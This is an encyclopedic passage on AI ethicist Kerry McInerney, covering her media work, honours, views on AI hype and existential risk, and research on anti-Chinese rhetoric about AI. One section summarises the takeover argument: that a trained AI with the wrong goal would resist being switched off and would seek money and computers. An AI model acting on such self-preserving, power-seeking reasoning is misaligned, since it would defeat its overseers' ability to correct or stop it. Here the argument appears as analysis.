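The talk starts from the two years she spent living at sea, which taught her values she wants to apply to AI. It is about AI's pollution and energy use, and her time at sea is presumably relevant partly because life on a boat makes it hard to ignore how much power you use and where your rubbish goes. She examines the movement for "sustainable AI" and draws on Indigenous thinkers.

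She also discusses two novels. Chen Qiufan's *Waste Tide* takes place on a Chinese island where migrant workers take apart the world's discarded electronics, and Larissa Lai's *Salt Fish Girl* moves between China's past and a future Canada under corporate rule. *Waste Tide* in particular is a good reminder that somebody has to deal with hardware after it is thrown away.

Three days later, McInerney recorded the BBC World Service programme *Forward Thinking: Can Feminism Fix the Internet?* at the Oxford Literary Festival. Nuala McGovern interviewed her in front of an audience at Worcester College, and the BBC released the 49-minute podcast version on 24 April.

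The programme argues that technology companies look for technical solutions to problems that are mostly social. According to the Oxford Literary Festival's *BBC World Service. Forward Thinking* (2024), McInerney thinks the web amplifies society's existing problems, so the organisations that deal with those problems offline should help solve them online. Her example is harassment. In the BBC's summary, she wants companies to stop treating it as a technical fault and to understand its social, political and psychological sides, particularly when the targets are women. A charity that supports victims of domestic violence, for instance, probably knows more than an engineer about how abusers use a partner's phone.

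She had made a similar argument against hiring software, and it has the same limit here. A filter that hides abusive messages doesn't make anyone less abusive, but it can help the recipient today, while changing attitudes takes decades. Her argument does hold against companies that rely on filters alone.

In the BBC's *Forward Thinking* (2024), McInerney recommends building AI on a small scale, with systems that take account of culture and gender and that developers tailor to local uses, rather than a single product for the whole world. This makes most sense for people whom global products serve badly, such as speakers of a language with little written material online. A local group also knows what it needs and can notice when the system fails.

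This approach has two difficulties. First, training a capable model is expensive, so most local groups will have to adapt one from a large company, and they will then depend on the kind of company that McInerney wants them to have an alternative to. Models that anyone can download reduce this problem because groups can run them on their own machines, but the groups still inherit whatever the original developer built in. Second, local control does not guarantee fairness. Local communities can be as sexist as multinationals, and a system designed to respect local culture may reproduce that sexism. McInerney's wish to take account of gender as well as culture suggests that she would not defer to every local custom, but someone would still have to decide which ones to accept.

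Her other appearances include Radio 3's *Free Thinking* and the comedy podcast *The Guilty Feminist*. She told the University of Auckland that since moving to the city she had interviewed Karen Hao, the journalist who wrote *Empire of AI*, at the Auckland Writers' Festival.

### Honours

McInerney's profiles list six honours from 2022 and 2023, of which three are selections and three are award shortlistings. The profiles do not list her as the winner of any of those three awards.

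| Honour | Year | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100 Brilliant Women in AI Ethics | 2022 | Selected |
| AHRC/BBC New Generation Thinker | 2023 | Selected |
| *Computing* magazine's list of rising stars | 2023 | Selected |
| Champion of Women, Champion of Innovation category | 2022 | Shortlisted |
| Women of the Future, Technology and Digital category | 2022 | Shortlisted |
| Women in Tech Excellence, Rising Star category | 2022 | Shortlisted |

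The New Generation Thinker selection has had the most visible effect on her career, since it led to the Radio 3 essay.

Sources differ on the name of the *Computing* list. LCFI, Greene & Heaton and the University of Glasgow call it "Rising Stars 30", Celebrity Speakers calls it "Rising Stars 30 under 30", and the Centre for Science and Policy calls it "30 Under 30". "Rising Stars 30" is probably right, because the 30 seems to be the number of people on the list. A later profile writer could easily have mistaken it for an age limit, as in the better-known "30 Under 30" lists.

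## Public statements on AI risk, hype and the US–China race

In her Corpus Christi profile, from about 2024, McInerney called AI taking over the world "an interesting question" but said it was "probably getting a little bit too much airtime" compared with issues such as AI's environmental consequences. The profile also raises AI's use of water and energy, and the few companies that dominate the market.

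Her wording is mild, and she does not say that AI takeover is impossible or that nobody should study it. She added that there was "a lot of distraction taking place" in discussion of AI. That is a separate claim, because takeover could get more attention than it deserves without taking any away from present harms.

Her view may have changed since. The publisher's description of *Reprogram* includes a complaint about tech bros' "wild fantasies", which suggests that her view had not changed much by 2026. But publishers often write such descriptions themselves, and it is unclear which fantasies are meant. The Good Robot's *Transhumanist Fantasies with Alexander Thomas* (2025) is not evidence of her view, because Drage conducted that interview.

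### Existential risk and colonial history

McInerney explained her reasons at more length in *Transhumanism and Existential Risk with Josh Schuster and Derek Woods*, an episode of the podcast The Good Robot. The episode probably dates from after September 2022, when Christina Gaw's project ended, because the credits list Gaw as the podcast's previous funder and Stiftung Mercator as its current one. Schuster and Woods wrote *Calamity Theory*, a critique of research on existential risk. Existential risk from AI is the possibility that it causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future.

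The guests focused on the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defined an existential risk as one that would wipe out Earth's intelligent life or permanently curtail its potential. They objected that past genocides hardly count under this definition, because humanity as a whole survived them. They also found it odd that Bostrom treats superintelligence as both the worst danger and the goal.

McInerney agreed that the field's main thinkers had not seriously dealt with race and colonialism. She gave the example of famine in the British Empire, which she said people still don't see as an existential risk to the groups that suffered it. She also said that people discussing risk tend to treat China as the threat and white men in Silicon Valley as the people in danger. She thought the field's idea of humanity was based on a "liberal humanist kind of individual", the same figure she had criticised in her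 thesis.

The famine example is a good objection to the way the field ranks past disasters, but it is irrelevant to how likely an AI takeover is. That depends on how AI systems work and what companies do with them, and researchers can be right about both even if they neglect colonial history. A takeover would probably also harm the people they have neglected.

Her criticism is stronger when applied to how people respond to a risk. Schuster described a lecture in which a well-known scholar of existential risk proposed researching how to trigger volcanic eruptions to cool the planet. The scholar did not mention asking the people who live near the volcanoes, many of whom are Indigenous. Woods conceded that much of the field now does policy research that doesn't rely on Bostrom's definition.

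### AI hype

McInerney has mostly let her guests discuss AI hype, meaning claims about AI's powers or importance that go beyond the evidence. In The Good Robot's *Why You Shouldn't Believe the AI Hype*, probably from early 2024, she and Drage interviewed the linguist Emily M. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna. Hanna described hype as excitement that plays on people's fear of missing out, mostly to sell things, and thought the people who spread it often believe it. Bender wanted people to stop saying "artificial intelligence" and instead name what each system automates. She also called the text that large language models generate "useless", which is hard to defend now that programmers use so much of it as working code.

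McInerney mainly asked questions, but she called surveillance software in schools "really frightening" and repeated an education researcher's worry that selling AI as a personal tutor ignores what schools do for society.

McInerney does not necessarily agree with everyone she invites. Bender and Hanna started their own podcast to critique a long blog post by Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a contributor to McInerney and Drage's *The Good Robot*. He also criticizes talk of AI causing human extinction.

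### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie argue that a focus on extinction may stop people from dealing with the harm AI does now. They say that people and institutions have limited attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it. This is plausible, but worry about one danger of a technology can also make people notice its other dangers. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says this is what usually happens.

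The best test so far is by the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024, mostly in the United States and partly in the United Kingdom. Participants read five news items about AI as an existential threat, five about its present harms, or five about its benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results.

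Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows the headlines' effect on ratings of present harms.

| Rating of present harms | Study | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted P |
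|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1–5) | 1 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| Capability (1–5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1–10) | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1–10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1–10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The P value, corrected for testing many hypotheses, is the probability of a result at least this strong if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually want it below 0.05. Only one result is below that threshold, and it goes against the distraction claim, because people who had read about extinction thought AI was more capable of causing present harms.

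The second study comes closest to supporting the claim. Its participants rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, perhaps because a biased hiring tool seems minor compared with human extinction. The effect did not appear in the larger third study, where participants also rated present harms above existential ones for both capability and likelihood, whichever headlines they had read.

This is good evidence that a few headlines don't make people stop caring about present harms, but McInerney was complaining about airtime. A survey respondent can rate every danger as serious, while producers with ten minutes for AI on a radio programme have to choose which dangers to cover. Reading five headlines once is also a poor approximation of years of news coverage. Hoes told the University of Zurich only that talk of distant dangers does not automatically make people less alert to current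 ones.

Institutions' actions after the extinction warnings of 2023 are more relevant, but the evidence is mixed. That May, leading AI scientists and executives signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In August, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million, more than twice its previous grant. President Biden's executive order on AI in October still covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. But at the British government's AI Safety Summit in November, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said national governments and existing international processes were better suited to handle present harms.

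Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who want the public more involved in governing AI, argue that messages about extinction have not mobilised people for long. They find that concern rises more when people hear about lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health. If so, warnings about extinction are unlikely to draw much public attention away from other subjects, though they may hold the attention of ministers and journalists better.

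### Does takeover get too much attention?

The researchers most worried about AI takeover start from the fact that AI companies are trying to build software that outperforms people at most tasks. The companies train these systems instead of programming them line by line, so nobody can look up what goals a system has ended up with. A capable system with the wrong goal would have a reason to stop people switching it off, because it could not achieve that goal once it was off. It would also have a reason to acquire money and computers, which help with almost any goal.

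Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), and add that humanity would not get a second attempt. Many researchers consider disaster much less likely, but Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction.

Huw Price, who helped to found LCFI, would take a much smaller chance seriously. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) argues that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. On this view, anyone who dismisses the concern has to be far more certain than the people who raise it. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. He suggests commercial aviation's rate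 of about one serious accident in ten million flights as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk from a technology that could destroy the species.

Price was answering an editorial in *Nature* that dismissed such concerns as fearmongering, and his argument is weaker against McInerney's milder position. He shows that takeover deserves serious work, but a risk can deserve more research and still get too much media coverage. His argument makes her comparison with environmental harm harder to defend, because people can measure AI's energy use and change course, while a loss of control might be permanent.

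Some of her colleagues take extinction seriously too. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a programme director at LCFI, discusses his survey of its possible causes in the podcast episode *Human extinction*. He and Cave have argued that today's choices about technology can limit what people can do later. If so, rules that address present harms may also help with future ones.

AI extinction risk also gets less airtime than it did when McInerney spoke. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, published by the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy in March 2026, describes how people moved on from discussing extinction and started using AI for work, school and planning children's birthday parties. Her complaint fits 2023 better than the time of that publication.

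That spring, Senator Bernie Sanders hosted a panel on AI's existential threat with Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the issue. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, Bender and Hanna (2026) treated the event as a descent into "doomerism". But AI agents now carry out long tasks with little supervision, which makes losing control of them easier to imagine than it was in 2024.

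### The "Yellow Techno-Peril"

The panel also included two Chinese scholars, and allies of the US technology industry criticised Sanders for it, according to Semafor's *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash*. McInerney had written about American suspicion of Chinese researchers in *Yellow Techno-Peril*, published in the journal *Big Data & Society* in June 2024. The paper's two themes, as given in its subtitle, are the "Clash of Civilizations" and "anti-Chinese racial rhetoric".

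She collected her material in 2022 and 2023 as a fellow of the AI Now Institute. She set up daily Google alerts for eight phrases, including "AI arms race" and "China US tech competition", picked out relevant articles and analysed their language. She concentrated on American media and did not examine how China uses AI.

McInerney finds that American commentators often present the AI race between the United States and China as a contest between civilisations. This echoes the political scientist Samuel Huntington, who predicted in 1993 that the main conflicts after the Cold War would be cultural. The journalist Craig Smith, for instance, attributed China's advantage in AI partly to Confucian philosophy, which supposedly makes Chinese citizens docile about the use of their data. Richard Moore, a US Air Force general, linked the ethics of American military AI to the country's "Judeo-Christian"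 foundations. McInerney objects that this framing makes government policies look like products of a fixed culture, so cooperation seems hopeless. She thinks it also shields the United States from criticism.

McInerney's term "Yellow Techno-Peril" combines the "Yellow Peril" with techno-Orientalism and applies both ideas to fears of Chinese AI. The "Yellow Peril" was the old idea that Asian people would overrun the West, and people who feared it made little distinction between Asian governments and Asian migrants. In the 1980s, Americans had similar fears about Japan, which they saw as technologically advanced but morally deficient. Scholars call this attitude techno-Orientalism. In The Good Robot's *Hot Take* on East Asia, probably from autumn 2023, McInerney gives the example of *Blade Runner*, which uses Asian imagery to depict a bleak future where people and machines are hard to tell apart.

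The harms she describes fall mainly on Asian Americans. She cites the killing of Vincent Chin, a Chinese American draftsman whom two men beat to death in Detroit in 1982. They blamed him for job losses that many people attributed to Japanese carmakers. Her more recent example is the China Initiative, a US Justice Department programme against economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022. Reporters for *MIT Technology Review* found that 88% of the people charged under the initiative were of Chinese heritage, and that the programme had widened to cover cases with any connection to China.

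The 88% figure is weak evidence of racial profiling, since even a fair programme against Chinese espionage would probably charge many people of Chinese heritage. The widening is better evidence, because it suggests that a link to China had itself become a reason for suspicion.

McInerney's quotations show that this rhetoric exists and resembles older fears, but not how common it is, because she searched for phrases like "AI arms race" and chose which articles to analyse. It is also unclear how much harm the rhetoric has caused. Chin died decades before anyone talked about an AI race with China, and the China Initiative covered far more than AI. Fear of China's growing power could have produced both the prosecutions and the rhetoric.

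### Rivalry and rhetoric

An obvious objection to McInerney is that the United States and China are rivals whatever words people use. CNAS (2023), a Washington security think tank, warns that autonomous weapons and war at machine speed could devastate humanity, and notes that Beijing already uses AI to repress the Uyghurs. More careful journalism would not remove either danger. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* reports that people in Beijing and in boardrooms worldwide, like Americans, think in terms of winners and losers, although nobody has a clear idea of what winning would look like.

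McInerney accepts much of this. In her hot take, she said she was not denying that the United States has "meaningful national security objectives", and she condemned the Chinese government's violence. In the article, she asks commentators to explain Chinese policies through politics and economics instead of culture, and to stop treating Chinese people as extensions of their government. Both requests are compatible with a hawkish policy toward China, including export controls.

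She also asks commentators to consider whether they should call the US–China competition over AI an arms race at all, which is harder for a hawk to accept. Her best support comes from Belfield, her co-chair at LCFI, and Christian Ruhl. They argue that the United States built up its nuclear arsenal largely because it wrongly believed that first the Nazis and then the Soviets were ahead. That is a good reason to check claims about Chinese AI, but it doesn't show that today's fears are also wrong. McInerney also warns that developers in a hurry may skip safety tests, which should worry anyone concerned about takeover as much as it worries her.

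Technology companies have their own reasons to talk about a race. When Mark Zuckerberg testified to the US Senate in 2018 after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, he warned that restricting American work on areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind China, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. By 2026, a group backed by technology figures was paying influencers to make videos that presented China as a technological threat, according to a WIRED report cited by Semafor.
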